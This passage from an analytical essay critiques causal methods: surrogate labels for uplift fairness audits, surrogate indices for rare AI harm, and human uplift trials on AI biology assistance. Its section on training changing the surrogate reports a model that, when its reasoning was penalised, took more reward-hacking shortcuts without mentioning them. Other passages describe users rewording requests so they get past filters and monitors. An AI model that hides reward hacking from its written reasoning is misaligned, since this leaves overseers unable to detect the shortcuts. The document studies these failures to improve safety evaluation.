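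These are reasonable points. The reused models have not seen the new campaign's outcomes, so they cannot have memorised them, which is the problem cross-fitting is meant to prevent. *Imbalance-Aware Uplift Modeling for Observational Data* proves that doubly robust estimates can have large bias and deviation when data are highly imbalanced and propensities are extreme. If only 1% of people get a treatment, φ multiplies the prediction errors for those people by 100. The surrogate score never divides by a propensity, so it is steadier, but it leaves any error in the models uncorrected.

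Kadıoğlu and Michalský also claim that their algorithm, unlike Kallus and Zhou's method, needs neither a randomised trial nor the assumption that treatment deters nobody. Kallus and Zhou need that assumption only to get a single figure, and without it they report a range. Kadıoğlu and Michalský's algorithm gives a single figure without the assumption by using predictions to fill in what the data do not determine. Without a trial, those predictions also depend on the usual assumptions about common causes and overlap.

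### The Starbucks test

To test the labels, Kadıoğlu and Michalský needed data that showed each person's outcome both with and without treatment. They chose a Starbucks dataset covering 17,000 customers and ten promotional campaigns, including discounts, buy-one-get-one-free offers and plain advertisements. Each offer ran for 3 to 10 days, so a customer who received one also had days in the same month without it. Kadıoğlu and Michalský used the customer's purchases during the offer as the treated outcome and purchases on the other days as the untreated outcome, scaling both to 30 days.

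This gave them an "oracle", an imaginary decision-maker who knows both outcomes and picks the more profitable option for every customer. In one of their examples, the oracle would not send an offer to a customer who bought nothing during the offer and spent $17.15 outside it.

For each campaign, they trained m₁ and m₀ on earlier months and tested them on about 2,500 customers in a later month. They compared the profit from treating the people the uplift model ranked highest with the profit from treating the people the algorithm labelled. When a tenth of customers got the offer, the labels closed an average of 44% of the gap between the uplift model and the oracle. The best result was in campaign 1 and the worst in campaign 8.

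| Profit when a tenth of customers get the offer | Campaign 1 | Campaign 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No offers | $7,581 | $8,662 |
| Uplift model | $6,847 | $8,697 |
| Surrogate labels | $7,778 | $9,077 |
| Oracle | $7,942 | $11,126 |
| Share of the gap closed | 85% | 16% |

The uplift model was a weak starting point. It earned more than sending no offers in only one of the ten campaigns, campaign 8, and only by $35. In five campaigns, it earned less than the expected profit from sending offers to a random tenth of customers, which can be calculated from the profits of sending offers to everyone and to nobody. Kadıoğlu and Michalský point out that they were not trying to build the best model, but measuring progress from a poor model makes the predicted labels look better. Measured from the profit with no offers, the labels close about 27% of the gap on average.

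A bigger problem is that the labels are produced using the outcomes. The uplift model has to select customers before the campaign, while the algorithm selects them afterwards, using data on who bought something. The algorithm could therefore close much of the gap even if its models had no predictive skill.

Suppose 5% of customers buy during an offer and, independently, 20% buy on the other days of the month, and every buyer brings the same profit. If a random 100 of 1,000 customers get the offer, 5 of them buy and so do 180 of the other 900, for a total of 185 buyers. The oracle would get 240, because 24% of customers buy in at least one of the two periods.

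Now suppose the models predict the same two rates for every customer. The algorithm keeps the 5 treated buyers and replaces the other 95 treated customers with untreated customers who bought nothing. About 5 of the replacements would have bought during the offer, and 19 of the customers they replaced would have bought without it. The total rises to about 209, which closes 43% of the gap. The same calculation for other budgets gives results close to those from the Starbucks data.

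| Share of customers who get the offer | Gap closed in the Starbucks test | Gap closed by models with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 25% |
| 10% | 44% | 43% |
| 15% | 54% | 57% |
| 20% | 65% | 68% |

The two purchase rates are made up, though both lie within the 2% to 25% range that Kadıoğlu and Michalský report for their data. If 3% of customers bought during an offer instead of 5%, the models with no skill would close 54% of the gap at a budget of 10%. If 10% bought, they would close 30%. Closing 44% of the gap is no evidence that the Starbucks models had any skill, though the match with the no-skill models does not prove that they had none.

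### Problems with the oracle

The customers in the test are simulated, although Kadıoğlu and Michalský present it as a real-world application. They cite Lee (2019) for the dataset, and *Implementing a Profitable Promotional Strategy for Starbucks with Machine Learning (Part 1)* explains that Starbucks supplied simulated data for an online data science course.

Even with real customers, the oracle would not provide both potential outcomes. A customer who gets an offer on Monday and none on Friday counts as two units, like the person who takes an aspirin for one headache and not for the next. The offer may also lead her to buy on Monday what she would otherwise have bought on Friday. Her Friday spending would then understate what she would have spent without the offer.

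Lee's rules for preparing the data add a further distortion. They count spending during an offer as a response only if the customer opened the offer while it was valid. A regular customer who buys her usual coffee without opening the offer therefore counts as buying nothing with the offer and something without it. She is a sure thing, but the data show her as someone the offer put off.

Lee also appears to have confused hours with days. The file records the time of each event in hours and the length of each offer in days. Lee describes a seven-day offer as completed 132 days after Starbucks sent it, but 132 hours is five and a half days. If the monthly data contain the same mistake, each "month" lasted 30 hours, and purchases counted towards a seven-day offer for only seven hours. Mpofu (2021), in *Optimising Starbuck's rewards program*, converts the hours to days before analysing the same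 data. The file records 76,277 offers received and 33,579 completed, or 44%, while Lee found that customers did not attempt the vast majority of them. Part of the difference is due to customers who completed offers without opening them.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský describe monthly records of the same form, covering 20 months, so their oracle probably contains the same error. If so, the 20 months are actually 25 days. The error could also help explain why sending everyone the offer in campaign 1 seemed to cut profit from $7,581 to $523.

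Two modelling choices can also distort the labels. The algorithm updates people's characteristics at the end of the campaign, and in this test those characteristics included running totals of past activity. Someone who buys because of an offer may then look like a regular buyer and lose her "persuadable" label. For example, if the update raises her predicted chance of buying without the offer from 10% to 40%, her score falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

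The other choice was to add synthetic buyers to the training data until half of the records were profitable, which helps a model learn about rare events but makes its predictions too high. This does little harm to a ranking by a single model, but it matters here because the algorithm compares predictions from two models with actual outcomes. In the lottery example, balancing the training data would raise the predicted untreated response rate in group B from 40% to 67%. B's treated responders would then score 0.33, below its untreated non-responders at 0.65, and would lose all their labels. The measured true positive rate in B would fall from 28% to 0% unless the analyst first converted the predictions back to the original scale.

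### The fairness results

Kadıoğlu and Michalský then used the labels to audit the uplift model in campaigns 1 and 8. A positive difference or a ratio above 1 means a higher rate for older customers, women or people with higher incomes.

| Measure | Age | Gender | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign 1: ratio of selection rates | 1.23 | 1.86 | 2.71 |
| Campaign 1: difference in selection rates | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
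| Campaign 1: difference in true positive rates | −0.026 | 0.008 | −0.022 |
| Campaign 1: difference in false positive rates | 0.021 | 0.073 | 0.127 |
| Campaign 8: ratio of selection rates | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Campaign 8: difference in selection rates | −0.006 | −0.027 | −0.040 |
| Campaign 8: difference in true positive rates | −0.020 | 0.013 | −0.035 |
| Campaign 8: difference in false positive rates | −0.007 | −0.036 | −0.045 |

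Kadıoğlu and Michalský treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, or a difference between −0.2 and 0.2, as acceptable. Five of the six ratios fall outside that range. All the measures that depend on surrogate labels fall inside it, and they conclude that this "boosts the confidence in the decisions of the uplift model".

The range for differences is far too wide to support that conclusion. They derive it from the 80% rule, which concerns ratios. In campaign 1, the ratio of 2.71 and the difference of 0.098 imply that the model selected about 16% of customers with higher incomes and 6% of the others. The ratio fails the test and the difference passes, although both describe the same two selection rates. If two groups are the same size and a programme treats a tenth of everyone, it could give every place to one group and only reach a difference of 0.2. False positive rates are also low when so few people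 get the offer, so the gap of 0.127 between income groups is large.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský report four measures that need labels, but these overlap, so the labels also add less information than four independent measures would. The difference in false negative rates is the difference in true positive rates with the sign reversed, and "average odds" is the mean of the differences in true and false positive rates.

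The differences in true positive rates are very uncertain too. A test month with 2,500 customers gives about 250 labels at this budget. If the labels were split evenly between two groups and the true positive rates were near 20%, the 95% interval would extend about 10 percentage points on either side of the estimated difference. None of the reported differences is larger than 3.5 points, and the tables contain no intervals.

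Some customers are also missing group information. Mpofu counts 2,175 people with no recorded gender or income, about 13% of the total, all listed as 118 years old. Kadıoğlu and Michalský replaced missing values with zeros. If they did so for income, the audit treated these customers as having an income of zero.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský tested whether the surrogate labels lead to profitable choices, but not whether they lead to accurate fairness measures. The oracle could have provided a direct test of that accuracy, at least within this dataset. They mention that an auditor could use the oracle's choices as the true labels. Comparing the resulting true positive rates with those from the surrogate labels would have shown how large the error was, but their 2024 tables contain only the measures that need no labels and the ones calculated from surrogate labels.

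### When the labels are usable, and how to check them

The scores are more useful than the labels. In the lottery example, they average 10 points, the true effect, among both treated and untreated people in each group. An auditor with accurate models could therefore stop before the final ranking and report each group's average score as an estimate of its average benefit. If the propensities are known and not extreme, the doubly robust score is safer for this.

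The predicted labels are reliable only when recorded characteristics predict both potential outcomes almost perfectly, so that a treated responder with a low predicted untreated outcome really is a persuadable. Few marketing datasets come close, because most people's decisions to buy are hard to predict. Kadıoğlu and Michalský acknowledge that the method may not help when the data contain too little signal to build a good model.

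An organisation that makes random exceptions to its selection rule can check the labels in several ways, and the first two need no new models:

- Compare predictions with outcomes in each group. Among people whom chance left untreated, the average of Y − m₀(x) should be close to zero, and among people whom chance assigned to treatment, so should the average of Y − m₁(x). The models in the lottery example would pass, so this check can reveal bad predictions but cannot validate the labels.
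- Run the algorithm on a lottery. In data from a randomised trial, count the treated arm as the people "selected" and calculate the true positive rate in each group. It should be close to the share of that group who got the treatment. In the example it should be 10%, and results of 100% and 28% would expose the problem at once.
- Test whether the labels predict benefit. Train a model to predict the label from characteristics recorded before treatment, then measure the treatment effect among people with high and low predictions in a new randomised sample. In the example, the labels go to 18% of group B and 2% of group A, but the trial would find the same effect in both.

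For the last check, comparing the measured effects directly is better than relying on a single ranking score. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) find in *Rethinking Causal Ranking* that uplift and Qini curves do not accurately rank people with negative outcomes, which can bias the evaluation.

An auditor can also compare the measured true positive rate with the range consistent with trial data. A rate outside the range must be wrong, unless sampling error explains it, but a rate inside the range may also be wrong. An auditor with enough randomised data for these checks can report average effects and the range itself, and has little need for predicted labels. The labels could still save effort if an organisation runs many similar campaigns but can run a proper trial in only a few of them. It would have to repeat the checks whenever the offer, the customers or the models changed.

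## Using early or proxy outcomes in place of harm

All the methods so far need a record of the outcome, and for serious harm from an AI system there may be none. Such harm is rare, so most trials would record no cases. It may come years after the conversation that contributed to it, and the people responsible usually hide what they did. Researchers also cannot ethically ask participants to attempt to cause such harm. Medical researchers face some of the same problems. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper about finding early measures for clinical trials, notes that these trials are often long and costly, particularly when the outcome is relatively rare, like a heart attack or an HIV infection. Researchers therefore look for a surrogate outcome that they can measure sooner.

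Suppose an AI company has a monitor that flags suspicious requests. In past data, harm followed 1 in 100 flagged requests and 1 in 10,000 unflagged ones. To test a filter that refuses some kinds of request, the company applies it to a random half of users. The monitor flags 4% of requests without the filter and 2% with it. If the filter reduces harm as much as these figures suggest, a trial would need about 159,000 requests per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. It would need only about 1,100 per arm to have the same chance of detecting the fall in flagged requests. To measure harm directly, the company would also have to trace it back to individual requests, which may be impossible.

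### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when an early measurement S can replace the final outcome Y. Among people with the same S and the same characteristics X, the final outcome must have the same distribution whether or not they got the treatment:

P(Y | S, X, T = 1) = P(Y | S, X, T = 0).

In the example, flagged requests must be equally likely to lead to harm with and without the filter, and the same must be true of unflagged requests.

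Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use this criterion to combine two datasets. One is a trial that records the treatment, the characteristics and the early measurements, but ends before the final outcome. The other is a set of past records with the early measurements and the final outcome, which need not include the treatment. The method has three steps:

1. In the past records, train a model to predict the final outcome from the early measurements and characteristics: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
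2. Use the model to compute a predicted final outcome for everyone in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two arms, as if it were the outcome itself.

For the filter, the predicted rates of harm are

without the filter: 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.0001 = 0.000496,

with the filter: 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000298.

The index therefore predicts a fall from 496 to 298 cases of harm per million requests, or 40%.

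This prediction is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the trial must be random, or at least share no unmeasured causes with the surrogates or the final outcome. Prentice's criterion must hold, which usually means that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the measured surrogates, and that nothing unmeasured influences both the surrogates and the outcome. The two datasets must also be comparable, meaning that people with the same surrogates and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both. The company can ensure random treatment by design, but it has to assume that the other two conditions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets cannot be used to refute the assumptions, because nobody's record contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

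Using several surrogates makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy. A clickbait advert attracts clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overestimate the advert's effect on sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, since people who click by mistake tend to leave quickly.

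### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside County, a trial had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, they tried to estimate the same effect from early data. They trained the index on 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

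| Early data used | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme got people into work quickly, but much of their advantage later faded. Projecting the effect from the first six quarters forward would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. Companies sometimes do the equivalent. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, uses the word "autosurrogate" for a short-run effect, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, used as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric.

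With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect. This was an easier test than predicting harm from flags, because those six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year outcome. A team working at the time would also not have known that six quarters were enough and one was not. With one quarter of data, people in the programme later did 5.2 points better than people in the control group with the same early records, so Prentice's criterion clearly failed. By six quarters this gap had fallen to 0.4 points. Comparability still failed a statistical test at six quarters, though Riverside differed from the other places by only about 1 point.

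The estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. Unless Prentice's criterion is assumed, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. The index's standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year trial, includes none of this uncertainty.

Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a "library" of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* provides another candidate, an index used to estimate a subscription business's revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting subscribers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safeguards, where the final outcome is harm.

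### The surrogate paradox

The prediction that the filter cuts harm by 40% assumes that users gave up on the missing flagged requests. Suppose instead that they reworded all of them to avoid the filter, and the new wording also gets past the monitor. Each reworded request still has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to harm.

| Requests, per million | Number | Chance of harm | Cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
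| Still flagged | 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| Reworded and now unflagged | 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| Other unflagged requests | 960,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 496 |

Harm has not fallen. Prentice's criterion fails because an unflagged request leads to harm about 3 times in 10,000 with the filter and once in 10,000 without it. If users reword only half of the missing requests, harm falls by 20% instead of 40%.

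Harm is so rare that a small change in risk can cause this error. Athey and colleagues show that if comparability holds, and the treatment changes the average outcome among people with the same surrogates and characteristics by at most c, the index is wrong by at most c. Here the predicted fall in harm is only about 2 cases per 10,000 requests, so a rise of 2 per 10,000 in the risk of unflagged requests can cancel it out.

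Harm could even rise if staff review flagged requests and prevent half the harm that would otherwise follow. A reworded request would escape review, so its risk would double to 1 in 50. The total would then be 200 + 400 + 96 = 696 cases per million, 40% more than without the filter, while the index would still predict 40% less.

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a well-known medical case. Patients with an irregular heartbeat were more likely to die of heart problems, so regulators approved a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

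The paradox can arise when the surrogate and the outcome share a hidden cause. In the filter example, some users intend harm, which makes them more likely both to send suspicious requests and to hurt someone. The filter changes how they write but not their intent. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such causes can violate Prentice's criterion even when the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. A product change might therefore increase users' short-term activity but make them less likely to stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the surrogate index for data with hidden common causes.

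The company can look for rewording directly. In the example, about 2% of the unflagged requests in the filter group are reworded dangerous ones, so a reviewer who reads a random 500 of those unflagged requests should see about ten. The reviewer has to recognise them and also read a sample from the other group for comparison, but this takes far less data than measuring harm.

### When training changes the surrogate

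*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a similar result from a training run at Google and gives it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of "reward hacking", or taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

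Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), specifies that the 61% is the fall in how often the model used words related to hacking. Over the same period, features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would then have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

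This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the features of the solutions are only a proxy for hacking. But in a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. Google could not have predicted this from past data on how often mentions accompany shortcuts, because the penalty changed that relationship. A surrogate is especially unreliable when the treatment acts on it directly, as when the filter blocks the same wording that the monitor flags.

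### Validating a surrogate across several trials

A single trial cannot fully validate a surrogate, even if it measures both the surrogate and the final outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the final outcome. Researchers therefore also compare results from many trials.

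For each completed trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome. They then leave out one trial, fit a line through the pairs from the others, and check how well the line predicts the effect on the final outcome in the omitted trial. The following made-up results come from trials of five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Fall in flagged requests | Fall in harm |
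|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 30% |
| D | 50% | 0% |
| E | 60% | 10% |

Flagged requests could be much more dangerous than unflagged ones in all five trials, which would make flags useful for deciding which conversations to review. But the safeguards that reduced flags most did not reduce harm most. The correlation between the reduction in flags and the reduction in harm is about −0.2, so the company should not use flags to choose between safeguards.

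*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the same distinction in cancer research. A surrogate has to predict outcomes for individual patients, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the final outcome. Time without relapse met both requirements as a surrogate for overall survival in colon cancer patients given drug treatment after surgery. Tumour shrinkage and time before the disease worsened did not meet both in most advanced solid tumours. A surrogate can therefore be valid for one disease and treatment but not for another.

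According to *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Tyler VanderWeele considers comparison across trials perhaps the most promising of four approaches to evaluating surrogates. This approach needs a lot of data because each trial must measure the final outcome. Five trials, each large enough to detect the filter's predicted effect on harm, would require about 1.6 million requests in total. Random error in each trial's estimates can also distort the line fitted across trials, so the analysis has to allow for it. Even then, the line is a guide only to safeguards that work in similar ways to those tested. For example, results for safeguards that users cannot get around reveal little about one they can avoid by rewording a request.

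### Predicting harmful uplift from safe tasks

Researchers cannot run trials with the real outcome for the most dangerous uses of AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) suggests ways to estimate "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow.

Vaccaro and colleagues would have participants do a safe "proxy task" that resembles the dangerous one. In their example, participants design a protocol for making a harmless protein instead of a plan for acquiring dangerous biological materials. They judge how similar two tasks are by scoring each on 18 characteristics, including the expertise it requires and how easily others could detect it. Before using a proxy for a dangerous task, researchers would have to show that the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 in new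 data. Researchers who run laboratory trials can also count the intermediate steps that participants complete.

R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction explains. An R² of 0.25 reduces the typical prediction error by only 13%, compared with predicting the average every time. The appendix sets a lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which is an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by 3%. Meeting either threshold could show that a proxy contains some information about the target, but it would not be enough to support a claim that a model is safe.

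The appendix also estimates how likely a proxy is to reach the required correlation, given its similarity to the target. For the protein task, with a similarity of 0.78, the estimate is 88%. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the parameters for illustration. With the same parameters, a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance, so the example is not evidence that similar tasks make better proxies.

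A more basic difficulty is that researchers must also measure uplift on the target tasks to validate a proxy. They can do this with pairs of safe tasks, but they must then assume that the relationship also holds for dangerous ones. This is the comparability assumption again, and they cannot test it for the dangerous tasks, which matter most. A proxy could fail if, for example, a model helps with the harmless version of a task but refuses the dangerous one.

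### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues would report uplift as a ratio,

U = performance with AI / performance without AI,

where both groups can use ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people perform five times as well with the model. The ratio is easy to understand, but it hides how common success is. It equals 2 if the success rate rises from 1% to 2%, and also if it rises from 40% to 80%.

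When nobody succeeds without AI but someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do before and needs the closest scrutiny. But this can easily happen by chance in a small trial. Suppose that 5% of people can do a task with or without the model, and that each group has 10 participants, as in one of the evaluations they review. The chance that nobody succeeds without AI is 60%, and the chance that at least one person succeeds in the other group is 40%. A useless model would therefore get an infinite ratio in 24% of trials. In another 36%, nobody in either group would succeed, and the ratio would be undefined.

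The average treatment effect avoids this problem because it is a difference rather than a ratio. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person in ten does with it, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, and a confidence interval would show how uncertain that estimate is.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that the ratio allows comparisons between studies with different measures, including subjective quality scores. Such comparisons are valid only if zero on the scale means no performance at all. On a scale from 1 to 5, an improvement from 2 to 4 gives a ratio of 2. If the researchers had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the improvement would be from 1 to 3 and the ratio would be 3.

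### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

A trial with people can take months, and developers may release a new model before it ends. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose a regression that predicts the uplift ratio of a new model from its scores on n benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ.

Researchers would estimate the coefficients β from earlier models that have benchmark scores and trial results. They would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast exceeds a threshold. The benchmark scores act as surrogates. The forecast is reliable only if a new model changes uplift through the abilities that the benchmarks measure and the past relationship between scores and uplift still holds.

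Little data is available for fitting such a regression. Only five of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list report a ratio, and those five cover four different tasks. One of the longest series for a single task comes from Anthropic, which tested how much its models help people to reconstruct a virus. The ratio was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. If these models had scored 50%, 70% and 80% on some benchmark, a straight line fitted to the three points would predict a ratio of 2.4 for a model that scores 100%. The 95% prediction interval would run from about 1.1 to 3.8, even ignoring the error in each measured ratio. Adding a second benchmark to the regression could make it fit all three points exactly, leaving no way to estimate its error.

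The ratios also vary for reasons that benchmark scores cannot explain. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later evaluation of the same model, on a task with the same description, gave 1.5. A regression on benchmark scores would forecast the same ratio for both.

Forecasts are least reliable for models stronger than any in the data, which are the ones developers most need to assess. In the example, no benchmark score can produce a forecast above 2.4, because scores stop at 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, so a developer who ran new trials only when the forecast reached 5 would never run one. A new model might also help people in ways that the benchmarks don't measure, for instance by identifying a beginner's mistakes.

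Developers who run trials only after a high forecast will not find out when a forecast was too low. The spot checks that Vaccaro and colleagues propose could reveal such errors, provided developers choose some of the models at random, including those with low forecasts.

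## Trials of how much AI helps people, and how their randomisation breaks

Forecasts and proxy tasks are only as reliable as the human uplift studies used to check them. Random assignment in these trials makes the groups with and without AI comparable at the start, but participants can later drop out, use AI against the rules, refuse to work without it or share what they have learned.

### The Active Site trial

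*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen for safety. The instructions set goals but gave no methods, so participants had to work out which materials and equipment to use.

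An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could search the web, and the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models themselves could help rather than how much the public versions would have. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

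The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing harmless virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

| Task | AI group (77) | Internet group (76) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 4 (−9 to 17) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 14 (−2 to 28) |
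| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Producing virus particles | 14 | 9 | 6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | −1 (−10 to 7) |

The interval in the last row includes a doubling of the success rate. The usual sample-size formula gives about 320 people per arm to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, but even that would need about 250. They had planned for novices to succeed at rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%, which were also higher than the actual rates.

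Because so few did, Hong and colleagues later fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so results from tasks that many people completed inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that the success rate is 1.42 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, and weak evidence for a modest one.

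### More progress, but not more completions

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. If the steps were independent, this result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the same people took part throughout and had to complete each step in a task before reaching the next, so an early lead in a task tends to persist through its later steps.

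Seven of the 22 steps also require no laboratory skill. Four record only that a participant reported starting a task, and three record only that a participant requested materials, correct or not. In the DNA task, AI users made their first request sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

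Progress is a valid surrogate for completion only if people who get equally far finish equally often in both groups, which is Prentice's criterion again. The trial's milestones, chosen in advance for each task, allow a rough check. In the DNA task, 22 AI users and 18 internet users passed the milestone, and 12 of those AI users (55%) and 14 of those internet users (78%) finished the task. If the AI users had finished at the internet group's rate, about 17 of the 22 would have done so. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap, but they don't support using that milestone as a surrogate.

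The milestone for growing cells was a better guide to who would finish, since 53 of the 58 AI users and 42 of the 49 internet users who passed it went on to complete the task. In the virus task, 14 AI users met the final standard but only 10 passed the milestone, so passing the milestone was not necessary for meeting the standard.

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, and an attacker might have more than eight weeks. But the only step at which the AI group fell behind was a final step, and it would take a longer trial to find out whether the group's lead at other steps results in more completions. Until then, we know from the step counts that AI helps novices get started, but whether it helps them finish matters more for safety.

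### Large gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

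Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of their study, assigning 47 people with technical backgrounds to do a long task with or without AI. Another 10 people answered the written questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Comparing each of these 10 people with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences in ability. But a fixed order is predictable, and what people learn from an AI model on one question may help them with the next, which they attempt without it. This carry-over would make the measured gain too small. In one of the long tasks, all participants also received a scientific paper that covered much of the solution, which probably also reduced the gain.

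These flaws seem unlikely to have produced a fourfold improvement, but the result does not carry over to the laboratory. If AI had multiplied the completion rate in the Active Site trial by 4.16, about 21 of the 77 AI users would have finished the core tasks, but only four did.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is a reasonable guess, but the studies also differed in their participants, assignment methods and definitions of success. Results within the Active Site trial point the other way, since AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which is manual work, and not at all with assembling DNA, the task that depended on analysing sequences on a computer.

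### When participants drop out

Twenty-five of the 153 people in the Active Site trial left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues analysed the results for growing cells both with and without them.

| Who is included | AI group | Internet group | Difference | P (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

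Only the second result passes the 0.05 threshold, but it is less trustworthy than the first. People attend after they are assigned to a group, so AI can affect who attends. Suppose that AI has no effect on success, and 50 of 100 people succeed in each group. In the AI group, bad advice discourages 20 of the 50 people who are failing, and they stop coming. Among regular attenders, the success rate is then 62.5% with AI (50 of 80) and 50% without it (50 of 100), so the analysis would find a gain of 12.5 percentage points even though AI had no effect on success.

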